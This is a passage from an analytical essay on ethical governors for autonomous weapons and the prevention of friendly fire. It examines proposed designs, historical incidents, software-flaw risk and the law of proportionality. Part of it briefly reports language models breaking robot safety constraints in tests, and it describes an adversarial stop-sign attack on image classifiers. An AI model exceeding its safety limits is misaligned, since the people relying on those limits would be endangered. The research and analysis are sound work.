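where P is the chance of the mistake and C is its consequence. This gives a commander one way to set different thresholds for different targets. Suppose he accepts an expected 0.02 friendly deaths per attack. If a vehicle that looks like an enemy jeep would have two people in it if it turned out to be friendly, the chance of a mistake can be at most 1 percent, so the threshold is 99 percent. For a troop carrier with ten people, the threshold is 99.8 percent.

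The formula leaves out the harm a spared enemy could do, so a commander who used it alone would set the same threshold for a parked troop carrier as for one whose gun was firing at his platoon. Its advantage is that he has to state a number, which investigators could later compare with what the weapon did. They can rarely find out how certain a pilot was.

No identification threshold can protect bystanders such as the squad behind the barn, and Trsek deals with them only in a brief note about close air support. By 2014 a US system in the Middle East could show a pilot the tracked friendly units nearest to a chosen target, and Trsek argues that an autonomous weapon could take account of the same positions. The note does not specify how close is too close, or what the weapon should do about units without trackers.

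### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much simpler design than Arkin's governor. People choose the target in the usual way. The weapon's own sensors scan the target area, and if they unexpectedly detect something clearly protected, such as the Red Cross symbol, certain sites, or signs of surrender, the weapon overrides the order and follows a failsafe instruction. It does not assess proportionality or identify enemies. Galliott and Scholz call this "minimally just", in contrast to Arkin's "maximally just" design, which they think is more likely to introduce fatal errors because it has to interpret so much more.

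By the definition used here, such a weapon is not autonomous, because a person has selected the target. But an engineer could put the same check in the seeker of a missile that an autonomous drone fires. The missile could then turn away if a friendly squad walked into the blast area ten seconds before impact. This is an important advantage over Arkin's governor, whose decision is final once the weapon leaves the aircraft.

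Galliott and Scholz begin by saying that future autonomous systems must not commit fratricide, but their list of protected things does not include friendly troops. Adding friendly markings to the list would be fairly simple in principle. If an officer accidentally sent his own position as the target, a missile that recognised the orange panels on his vehicles could abort the attack, even though everybody in the chain of command believed the coordinates were right.

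The word "unexpectedly" would avoid some of the rigidity of a fixed 200-metre ban. If a ground commander has asked for fire close to his own troops, planners can set the weapon to allow for friendly markings there, and it will continue. If nobody has mentioned friendly troops, a single marking is a reason to stop. This allowance would need careful limits, because a weapon set to allow for one friendly squad near the target might not stop if another arrived.

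Markings on friendly tanks differ from the Red Cross symbol in other ways. The Red Cross symbol is public and rarely changes, and Galliott and Scholz want all countries to share the images and code so that researchers can find weaknesses. An army would be reluctant to publish pictures of its current markings, because the enemy could paint them on its own tanks. The army could change its markings often, but then some units would display old ones, as happens with IFF codes. Faking the Red Cross symbol to avoid attack is a war crime, and Galliott and Scholz suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross, but no neutral organisation keeps a list of friendly tanks.

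An enemy might also try to make a real marking unreadable to the software. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, researchers altered a stop sign with marks that looked like ordinary wear, and a neural network classified every image as a 45 mph speed limit. Another team repeated the test with software that finds the sign in the scene before classifying it, and it recognised the stop sign every time. Galliott and Scholz think it would be hard to fool such a system from all angles and distances, but accept that this needs more research. For friendly troops, dust and smoke are probably a more common problem than deliberate tampering.

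Dust matters so much because this weapon, unlike Arkin's governor, carries out the order to attack unless it sees a marking. It could add some protection for friendly troops, but it would be a poor substitute for good identification before launch. The squad behind the barn would also need a radio beacon, since a camera cannot see panels through a wall. Galliott and Scholz already include beacons as a possible signal of surrender, so a beacon for friendly troops would fit their design.

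Their paper argues for the idea and does not report a prototype. *Taming the Killer Robot*, a later article by Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, still presents it as a framework to guide weapon design.

### Restricting weapons after harm

The ethical adaptor switches off a robot's weapons as a "guilt" score rises. After a single friendly casualty, it disarms the robot completely, though the robot can still do reconnaissance.

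The published description doesn't make clear whether friendly casualties that the governor predicted add to the guilt score. In the formula, every friendly casualty counts, whatever the estimate was. But Arkin and colleagues specify that the adaptor computes guilt only when the observed harm exceeds the estimate by a set margin. If the program applies that test first, a friendly death that the governor predicted when it approved the strike might add nothing to the score. The adaptor would then avoid disarming a robot for an approved risk, but it would also fail to respond if the governor kept approving strikes that killed friendly forces.

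The adaptor could prevent more friendly fire if mistakes tend to repeat. Suppose a robot makes ten strikes per mission, each with an independent 1 percent chance of hitting friendly forces, for an average of 0.1 such strikes per mission. If the adaptor detects the first one immediately and disarms the robot, the average falls to about 0.096, because a second mistake on the same mission was unlikely anyway.

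Suppose instead that 990 missions in 1,000 go perfectly, but in each of the other ten the software mistakes an allied unit's vehicles for the enemy's and attacks ten of them. The average is again 0.1, but the adaptor would reduce it to 0.01. Image software tends to repeat its mistakes, so this second example may be closer to reality. The adaptor can respond only after somebody reports the first mistake, because a robot that has labelled allied vehicles as enemies will record the attack as a success.

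The adaptor also relies on the robot surviving to fire again. A drone that explodes on its target has no other weapons to switch off. In a group of such drones, the adaptor could disarm those that have not yet attacked, but the drones would have to share the score by radio, which could be jammed.

### Whether a governor should learn

After a mission, the adaptor was supposed to help turn mistakes into new prohibitions, but the designers had not built that part. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, considers the lack of learning a serious weakness of Arkin's governor. In *Humanitarian Algorithms*, he objects that the governor is a bottleneck that only restrains attacks another system has already generated. It can check only a finite set of situations, and a battlefield produces far more than anyone can write rules for. He fears that it would block so many legitimate attacks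 that armies would find the weapon useless.

The bottleneck is partly intentional, because a check that some attacks could bypass would be less useful. Evaluating a few dozen true-or-false rules also takes a computer very little time. Waiting for an IFF reply or a second camera image takes longer, but Musandu's own system would need that information too. The worry about incomplete rules is more serious than the complaint about the bottleneck, because Arkin's robot holds its fire when no obligation applies.

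Arkin deliberately left learning out. In the Robohub interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), he explains that a robot that learned in the field might start to generalise about who counts as a target, though he accepts learning after the mission. His caution seems reasonable given the risk of friendly fire. A robot that had attacked several enemy soldiers carrying a certain rifle might learn to treat that rifle as the mark of an enemy, and then attack a friendly soldier who had captured one.

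The two positions overlap, because Musandu also wants to restrict unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns without labelled examples. He would allow a weapon to use it to restrain or inspect proposed attacks, but not to start them. A governor could follow that rule by learning only new reasons to refuse, such as how to recognise an allied army's new truck after a near miss. Over a long campaign, such a robot could come to refuse too often, and an enemy who understood the process might teach it to spare enemy trucks, so people would still need to review what it had learned.

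Musandu's alternative is a protocol that uses "codified keys". Each time the weapon senses a target, it creates a time-stamped record. One field labels the target as hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined. These labels are better for preventing friendly fire than Arkin's combatant and noncombatant labels. Another field lists friendly weapons and support systems nearby. Fourteen switching rules then start, block or stop an attack. If a record triggers more than one rule, the weapon waits for a new record.

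One rule in Musandu's protocol resembles the minimally just weapon. Under it, a missile in flight could abort its attack if it detected that the "man" planting a roadside bomb was a toddler playing marbles. The protocol records a list of nearby friendly systems but does not specify how to use it, since none of the fourteen rules explicitly refers to the list. Another rule has the robot return fire at the source of any hostile action. If a friendly patrol shot at the robot by mistake, that rule could cause a second friendly-fire incident. A "gotcha" rule lets the weapon attack after learning from observation that a target is hostile, which is hard to reconcile with Musandu's limit on learning. He proposed the protocol but did not write the software for it.

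### What a proof guarantees

A test can show that a governor behaved properly in the situations that engineers tried. Formal verification is meant to provide a stronger result, a mathematical proof that a program always has a certain property. One method, model checking, checks every state that a model of the program can reach. If the property fails in any of them, the checker can produce the sequence of steps that led there. For example, if engineers used it to check that the robot never fires while the operator's stop is on, it should quickly find the problem with the override table.

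*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, an agent that chooses a plan for an unmanned aircraft in a simulated emergency. A separate planning system proposes several plans and labels each with the rules it would break, such as a rule of the air or the rule against colliding with people. ETHAN then ranks the plans by a fixed ethical policy. Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues used model checking to prove that ETHAN follows this policy, and in particular that it picks a plan that breaks a rule only if the other available plans are worse.

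They also verified a system based on work by Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. That group's small robots simulate the outcome of each possible action, including where nearby people and robots are likely to move, and choose the action with the best score. A similar simulation might help a governor predict where a friendly squad will be when a bomb lands. None of these systems controlled weapons, but the verification method could apply to a governor whose rules are short and explicit. The planner or targeting software can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, as long as it only proposes actions.

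It would be useful to prove that the governor never permits an attack when it believes a friendly soldier is within the weapon's radius. A squad, however, would want a guarantee that the governor never permits an attack when a friendly soldier is actually within the radius, which follows from the first property only if the governor's beliefs are always true. Analysis of the program's code cannot establish that they are, because their accuracy depends on batteries, dust, enemy jamming and whether soldiers remember to switch on their trackers.

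Suppose friendly soldiers are within the radius in 5 percent of proposed attacks, and the robot fails to detect them in a tenth of those. Even with a perfect proof, the governor could permit attacks that endanger friends in 0.5 percent of all cases. A bug that made it ignore the rule in 1 percent of the cases where it detected friends would add only about 0.045 percentage points. With these numbers, better position data would prevent about eleven times as many mistakes as the proof. A worse bug could easily reverse that, so there is good reason both to improve the data and to prove that the governor follows its rule.

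Dennis and Fisher suggest separating the program that applies the rules from the programs that gather evidence. Engineers could then prove that the rules work as written and measure the accuracy of the evidence separately. One evidence program could handle only friendly positions and report how old each one was.

A proof also cannot show whether the rule itself is adequate. If the rule defines "near" as 50 metres for a bomb that is dangerous at 200 metres, a model checker can still prove that the governor applies the definition correctly.

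### Benchmarks and language models

*ASIMOV* (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. It aims to develop benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult a use of an autonomous system would be and how ready a particular system is for that use. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for a systematic breakdown of ethical values, methods for evaluating systems against them, and a prototype evaluation system. In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024).

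According to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months. Keller compares the planned measurements with technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that engineers still use to rate a technology's maturity. *REBAR* (Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness), a DARPA-funded benchmark from May 2026, is probably one result of the programme.

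Benchmarks and readiness levels don't stop a weapon from firing, but they could still help with friendly fire because they separate how hard a situation is from how ready a robot is to handle it. A single safety score would mislead commanders because a robot's record depends so much on how many friends are around it. A benchmark could instead specify the share of friends among the contacts, the age of the position data and the amount of jamming, and report how the robot performed at each level. DARPA's stated aims refer to military values in general and don't single out friendly fire.

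Google has an unrelated set of robot-safety tests, also called ASIMOV, that does not involve weapons. Some of its questions test whether a model keeps to the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. *ARC* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all broke safety constraints at least 30 percent of the time when they had to reason about the robot's limits, physics and images together. These models came out in 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the figure is probably out of date.

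The results are relevant because a language model could do part of a governor's job. A commander could write "do not fire within 200 metres of friendly troops unless their commander has accepted the risk", and the model could compare a proposed attack with that sentence without anyone first translating it into logic. The model might also flag problems the rule's author had not considered, such as an enemy truck that is probably carrying prisoners.

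*ARC* argues that testing a model's behaviour doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site, and proposes extra layers of certification and authorisation for that. Rules of engagement are similarly specific. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) presents a benchmark for legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in language models that make military decisions. It too treats such tests as necessary but insufficient, partly because they cannot fully predict how a model will behave in real conditions. These projects test models or propose ways to govern robots, but they do not provide evidence that a language model can reliably check attacks against rules of engagement.

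If an army did use such a model, the safest arrangement would probably be to keep the fixed rules and let the model only add refusals. If the model missed a violation, the robot would then be no more dangerous than before, provided nobody had relaxed the fixed rules because they trusted the model. Wrong refusals would still be a problem. Suppose the fixed rules would permit 1,000 proposed attacks, 50 of which would endanger friendly troops in ways the rules don't cover. A model that recognised 70 percent of these would block 35. If it also wrongly refused 5 percent of the other 950, it would block about 48 sound attacks.

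That might be a good trade if most of the 48 targets were parked trucks, but a very bad one if they were machine-gun crews firing at friendly troops. The model would also depend on the same position reports as the fixed rules, so it would be no better at protecting a squad missing from them.

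## What real incidents suggest a governor could prevent

Nobody appears to have published a field trial testing whether an ethical governor prevents friendly fire, so the next best evidence comes from real incidents that investigators have explained in some detail. For each incident, we can ask what information the people and machines involved had, and whether a governor with the same information would have blocked the attack.

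This method makes governors look better than they are. A governor that blocked every attack would have prevented every incident below, and the inquiries do not record how many justified attacks a given rule would also have blocked. All the incidents with known causes involved mistaken targets. None resembles the squad behind the barn, so they do not test the proportionality calculation.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

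In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs fighters, knew the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the fighter pilots, and never labelled the radar contacts as friendly or hostile.

Trsek reconstructs the decision this left to the pilots. To fire, they needed at least no sign of a friend, a positive sign of an enemy, a clear field of fire and a target inside the no-fly zone. The helicopters answered a basic IFF query with the wrong code for the area. An encrypted query got one valid friendly reply, but later attempts by both fighters failed. The pilots then flew past for a look, and the lead pilot took the helicopters for Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq used. Black Hawks with external fuel tanks look a lot like Hinds with weapons pods.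 The pilots also did not contact the airborne command team, a step their rules of engagement required.

Trsek argues that an autonomous weapon might well have done better. It would have had sharper optics and a database of images, and would have broken off the attack if its confidence fell below a set threshold. Fatigue and eagerness to record a kill would not have affected it. Trsek is also virtually certain that it would not have skipped a required step. But he accepts that it would also have fired if it had made the same visual mistake, and that nobody can prove what would have happened.

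The point about the skipped step is the strongest, because a program that requires a confirmation cannot skip it. The call might not have saved the helicopters, since the AWACS crew had already failed to pass on what they knew, but a governor that blocked firing until it received a clear answer would at least have delayed the attack. The image database is less reassuring, because the software could have repeated the pilots' mistake if its designer had included only Black Hawks without fuel tanks.

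The single valid reply might have been enough to prevent the attack, depending on how the governor used it. Suppose that friends and enemies are equally common, and that the software is 45 times as likely to report a Hind when the target is an enemy as when it is a friend. Suppose also that nine in ten friendly transponders answer 95 percent of queries, that the rest are faulty and answer only 25 percent, and that an enemy triggers a valid reply once in a thousand queries. If the governor uses only its latest query, which got no reply, it calculates a 99.7 percent probability that the target is an enemy. If it uses all four queries, one of which got a valid reply, the probability falls to about 81 percent, and with a threshold of 95 percent it holds its fire.

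A governor would probably have held fire if it had kept the reply in memory or required the call, but otherwise it could easily have approved the attack.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. They had complied with their rules of engagement.

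Given the same information, a simple governor would also have fired, probably sooner than this crew did. Like the crew, it would have taken the computer's label, checked for a friendly reply and found that the rules allowed an attack.

The ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) says no single cause was to blame and lists the failure of the Tornado's IFF among several factors. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the IFF equipment, though the Tornado's crew thought it was working normally. The battery also had no voice or data link to its battalion headquarters, which may have made it harder to get the codes for one type of IFF query.

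The rules also contributed. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover types from around the world, and the Tornado matched them as it descended to land. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a discussion thread that reproduces parts of the official summary, includes the board's finding that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft from this mistake. The Army also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado.

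A governor could impose such a delay, but waiting is dangerous if the missile is real. Let q be the chance that the contact is a friendly aircraft with two people on board. Suppose waiting would certainly save them, but if the contact is a missile, waiting adds 20 percentage points to the chance that it kills a battery crew of five. Waiting then saves lives on average if

2q > 0.2 × 5 × (1 − q),

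which means that q must be more than one in three. If waiting adds only 5 points to the risk, q need only be more than one in nine. An uncrewed battery could wait more often, as Arkin argues robots can, although a delay might still endanger the people it was defending.

Patriots were involved in two more incidents in the same war. On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In the other, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US F-16, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. A governor on the F-16 might have prevented that strike if planners had loaded the positions of friendly batteries before take-off. But the pilot had reason to think something was about to shoot at him. If the radar had been Iraqi, a rule that simply blocked his attack could have got him killed.

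Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion. If so, two of the eleven objects they shot down were friendly aircraft. Eleven is too few to estimate a rate, but one would expect a high proportion of the objects shot down to be friendly where coalition aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance. SpaceNews reports that the panel found the system had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also found that identification systems had performed poorly and that the Army could not combine the Patriot's radar data with that from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as calling the underlying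 problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had properly fixed it.

People decided to fire on the Tornado, so more human involvement alone would not have saved it. They had a false symbol and no connection to anyone who could correct it. People help most when they have information the machine lacks, or the time and training to doubt what it shows them. Combining the sensor data seems the more promising recommendation for a governor, since another radar might have tracked the Tornado from the moment it crossed the border.

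### A Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 2009

In August 2009, a US Army Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst when its leader approved an attack on the wrong location. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) reports that he had radio intercepts indicating that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers had reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team had confirmed it. The attack wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

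A governor with the same inputs would very likely have approved the attack, though it might have given the three reports less weight because they may not have been independent. If each report were independently ten times as likely when the enemy was there as when friends were, the three together would favour the enemy by 1,000 to 1. But snipers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see an enemy, and a machine-gun team may repeat what the snipers have reported. If the later reports only echoed the first, the three together would favour the enemy by only 10 to 1. Starting from even odds, that gives a certainty of 91 percent, which is below a 95 percent threshold.

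Ramos concludes that armies should not let machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. On a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to tell which. Ramos argues that software only matches patterns in its data: "AI computes; it does not judge." He thinks more data and computing power will not change this.

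That is a strong claim about a technology improving so quickly, and his own firefight does not support it very well. A person exercised judgement that day and still made the mistake. Judging intentions also matters more for telling civilians from fighters than for recognising friends, because a friendly soldier who looks exactly like an enemy can still carry a tracker. Reliable positions for every Ranger might have prevented the attack, and providing them is largely a data problem. Ramos concedes that a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

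His contrast between the sky and the ground doesn't fit friendly fire very well either. The Black Hawks and the Tornado were in open sky, and the shooters could detect them but didn't have reliable information about whose they were, so clutter wasn't the problem.

The incident does support the weaker conclusion that a person should be able to stop the shooting and answer for it. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision, and software cannot accept blame in that way. A governor that combined the feeds and warned him about contradictions would leave that responsibility with him, and it could still block fire on a position where its data showed Rangers.

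### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were about to land on an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had just attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for another cruise missile.

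The short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mostly describes human failings: too little joint training, too little cohesion across the carrier group, and a crew that did not speak up forcefully. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan the previous day's attack on the Houthis.

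But the equipment was also failing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the IFF system had malfunctioned repeatedly for weeks and that the strike group had done essentially nothing about it. Link 16, the network ships and jets use to share positions, regularly went down. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

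In this incident, a governor's decision would have depended on the information it received. Given only the ship's identification of the jet and the absence of an IFF reply, it would probably have approved both shots. The investigators, however, judged the commanding officer's decision wrong given the "totality of information available". Somebody in the group knew that jets were coming in to land, that IFF had been failing, and that people were calling for a ceasefire. A governor that also received this information should have held fire.

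The most useful addition would have been regular IFF queries to units already known to be friendly. The cruiser's own helicopter was nearby, and if the helicopter's radar track had shown no IFF reply, the governor could have stopped treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. IFF also failed in the Black Hawk and Tornado incidents, so this seems to be one of the most promising checks a governor could make.

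A governor could also have compared each track's speed with a landing jet's, which is normally much slower than a cruise missile's. A safe corridor for landing jets would be riskier, because an enemy who learned where it was could send a missile down it.

Some people tried to stop the firing, but the rest of the crew ignored or did not hear them. An electronic stop that blocked the launcher would not have depended on someone hearing a shout in a noisy control room. It might at least have prevented the second launch, which came about a minute after the first missile hit.

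Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators blamed the crew partly for relying too much on the ship's technology. In Trsek's other example, the crew made the opposite mistake. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, several of its crew reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a steady climb. A governor that read the recorded altitude directly would have avoided that mistake. The *Gettysburg* also used Aegis, but software faults affected what its crew saw, and a governor reading the same data would have received the same false information.

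### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The loss of three US F-15Es in Kuwait in March 2026 is too recent to show whether a governor could have prevented it, because no inquiry has published the cause. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the losses without a cause.

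In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot says that a pilot should first send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes, look at the aircraft. Even a switched-off transponder would not justify firing at an aircraft that showed no hostile intent. A governor that enforced those steps might have saved the F-15Es, but this is little more than a guess because it is unclear whether their transponders were on or what the Kuwaiti pilot saw.

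On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft targeted it by mistake. The pilot ejected and is in good condition, and a full investigation is under way. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) adds that the Pentagon will now call friendly fire "Incorrect Targeting". Taken literally, the new term leaves out the bystander case, in which the targeting is correct.

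The *Gettysburg*, Kuwait and Hormuz losses all came during or soon after drone or missile attacks. People who expect a missile may be more likely to identify a contact as one, and so may a governor set to treat most contacts as hostile. But many friendly jets may also be in the air, responding to the attack.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy discovered that the problem linking IFF to the ship's other systems also affected ships other than cruisers. A Navy officer said that it was "across the board", and the service has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. More than 30 of its warships had taken part in the fighting, but only the *Gettysburg* is known to have shot down a friendly jet. One explanation is that crews in different situations did not all respond to bad data in the same way.

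*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that this variety among people is an important protection, and that autonomous weapons would remove it. Scharre, a defence analyst, accepts that an autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a person. But he worries that because identical weapons run identical software, one flaw could make many of them attack friendly forces at once, which he calls "mass fratricide".

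He compares three weapons that could all use the same device for finding radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy drone circles for more than two and a half hours, looking for a radar to crash into. A hypothetical reusable drone could attack several radars on one flight. If the device mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, a pilot could stop after one HARM shot. Commanders could stop launching Harpies but might be unable to recall those in the air, and the reusable drone could go on attacking until it ran out of missiles. The harm depends on how much a weapon can destroy before somebody stops it.

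Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks. Each attack might have an independent 0.1 percent chance of hitting friendly forces. Alternatively, there might be a 0.1 percent chance that a shared flaw makes all 1,000 attacks hit friendly forces, and otherwise none do.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attacks that hit friends | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none do | 37% | 99.9% |
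| Chance that ten or more do | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 1 | About 32 |

An army can replace a vehicle lost every few weeks much more easily than a thousand lost in one night, even if the average number of losses is the same. After losing a thousand at once, the army could face an enemy attack before it recovered. If the mistakes come one at a time, commanders can also learn from the first and change the rules before the next.

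The two risks also look very different in testing. If each attack had an independent 0.3 percent chance of hitting friendly forces, a run of 1,000 attacks without a mistake would happen only 5 percent of the time. A run of that length is therefore fairly good evidence that the risk is lower, but it provides almost no evidence about a flaw that appears only in conditions the testers did not try. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the fault, even though everyone knew the line was there.

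Scharre cites estimates that very careful testing can reduce software errors to 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most presumably harmless. A governor with 5,000 lines might have one or two, which is a good reason to keep it small. But the governor would still depend on image software that could cause every drone to mislabel the same friendly vehicle.

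Scharre may overestimate how much people differ. An army gives its crews the same training and displays, so they can share mistakes too. A single person can also repeat a mistake quickly, as the Kuwaiti pilot did if the reports are right. Still, his mistake could not make a thousand other pilots fire at the same moment, while a faulty software update could do something close to that.

### Limiting a shared flaw

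The simplest safeguard against a shared flaw is to use the weapons in stages. An army that planned 1,000 attacks could launch ten drones first and check what they had hit. If a flaw made every attack go wrong, the army would lose ten friendly vehicles instead of 1,000, and the average loss in the example would fall from 1 to 0.01. The check would have to be independent of the drones, which would record such mistakes as successes.

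Staging fails if the flaw stays hidden during the first attacks. For example, the flaw might appear only when the enemy starts jamming or the date changes, with hundreds of drones already in the air. Staging also warns the enemy, so commanders who want to overwhelm a target all at once will be tempted to skip it.

An army could also use different software on different drones. Suppose it divides the 1,000 attacks equally between two programs, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of a flaw that makes all its attacks hit friends. The average number of attacks that hit friends is still one, but the chance of all 1,000 going wrong falls to one in a million. If every attack instead needs approval from both programs, the average falls to 0.001. But the pair would also refuse more sound attacks, almost 10 percent if each program independently refuses 5 percent.

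These figures depend heavily on the programs failing independently. If a tenth of the flaws affected both, requiring approval from both would still leave an average of 0.1, a hundred times the calculated figure. Programs built by two teams could share flaws if they were trained on the same photographs or read friendly positions from the same network. It would be better for them to use different evidence, such as a camera for one and IFF replies for the other.

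Scharre's preferred check is a person who approves each target. That person may still make a mistake, but can usually keep it from being repeated many times if he learns of it soon enough. The *Gettysburg* incident shows how little time there can be. People who see only the machine's false picture of the situation may also keep approving its mistakes.

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* suggests "human circuit breakers", like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. It notes that the Patriot crews in 2003 could turn their systems off by hand. No one can do that to a drone fifty kilometres away, and a remote kill switch works only if the radio link survives and the faulty software still responds to it.

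Engineers would need to build the limit into such a drone before launch. They could give it less fuel or fewer missiles, or fit a timer that disarms the warhead without relying on the drone's software. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour can travel 250 kilometres in two and a half hours. With a ten-minute timer, it could carry a live warhead no further than about 17 kilometres from its launch point. The timer would also cut short some legitimate attacks, and it could not protect friendly forces within those 17 kilometres. But it would still work if the enemy jammed the radio or nobody noticed the first mistake.

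## What the law requires when friendly forces are at risk

The laws of war have detailed rules about harm to civilians near a target and almost none about harm to the attacker's own soldiers. If a drone bombs an enemy mortar crew and kills a friendly squad behind a nearby barn, the drone's commander has probably not broken any treaty, though the same strike might have been a serious violation if a farmer's family had been sheltering there instead. Friendly soldiers have some legal protection, mostly from orders, military discipline and their own country's courts.

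### What legal proportionality weighs

The proportionality rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts that a rule of proportionality binds it.

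The proportionality rule depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so an attack can be lawful even if it kills many civilians through bad luck. The rule sets no number for "excessive", and only harm to civilians and their property counts. If a civilian interpreter is with a friendly squad near the target, expected harm to the interpreter counts but harm to the soldiers doesn't. Lawyers disagree about whether harm to wounded soldiers and prisoners counts, which would matter in an attack on an enemy truck carrying captured friendly troops.

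Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty is easier to meet with weapons that can turn away in flight, but a friendly squad walking into the blast area would not trigger it.

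The duty to verify could protect the lost patrol by accident, because a robot that needs positive evidence of enemy soldiers will often hold its fire when that evidence is unclear. But the main legal question is whether the men are civilians, and a robot can get that right without identifying their army. Article 36, which requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, has a similar gap. A drone that reliably told soldiers from civilians but often confused the two armies might well pass.

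### When protecting soldiers counts as military advantage

Protecting friendly soldiers can also count as part of an attack's military advantage. If the mortar crew is shelling a friendly platoon, destroying the crew will probably save some of the platoon, and few lawyers would deny that this is a concrete and direct advantage.

The dispute is over whether military advantage includes the safety of the soldiers carrying out the attack. Suppose a commander could send infantry to clear the farmyard, or bomb it from a safe height at greater risk to civilians. Australia and New Zealand declared when they ratified the treaty that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. On that view, the commander can count the infantry's safety as part of the advantage of bombing. Critics reply that "concrete and direct" refers to what the attack achieves against the enemy, such as destroying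 a mortar. They worry that counting the attacker's safety would justify far too much harm to civilians, since more firepower nearly always makes the attacker safer.

In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor listed unresolved questions about the proportionality rule, including how far a commander must endanger his own forces to limit civilian harm. States still disagree on that question.

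Attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The UK and several other states interpret "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations, so the law might not require a precaution that would get many soldiers killed. This seems the safer way for a governor to take account of soldiers' lives, because it limits the precautions an attacker must take for civilians without treating each soldier saved as a reason to accept more civilian deaths.

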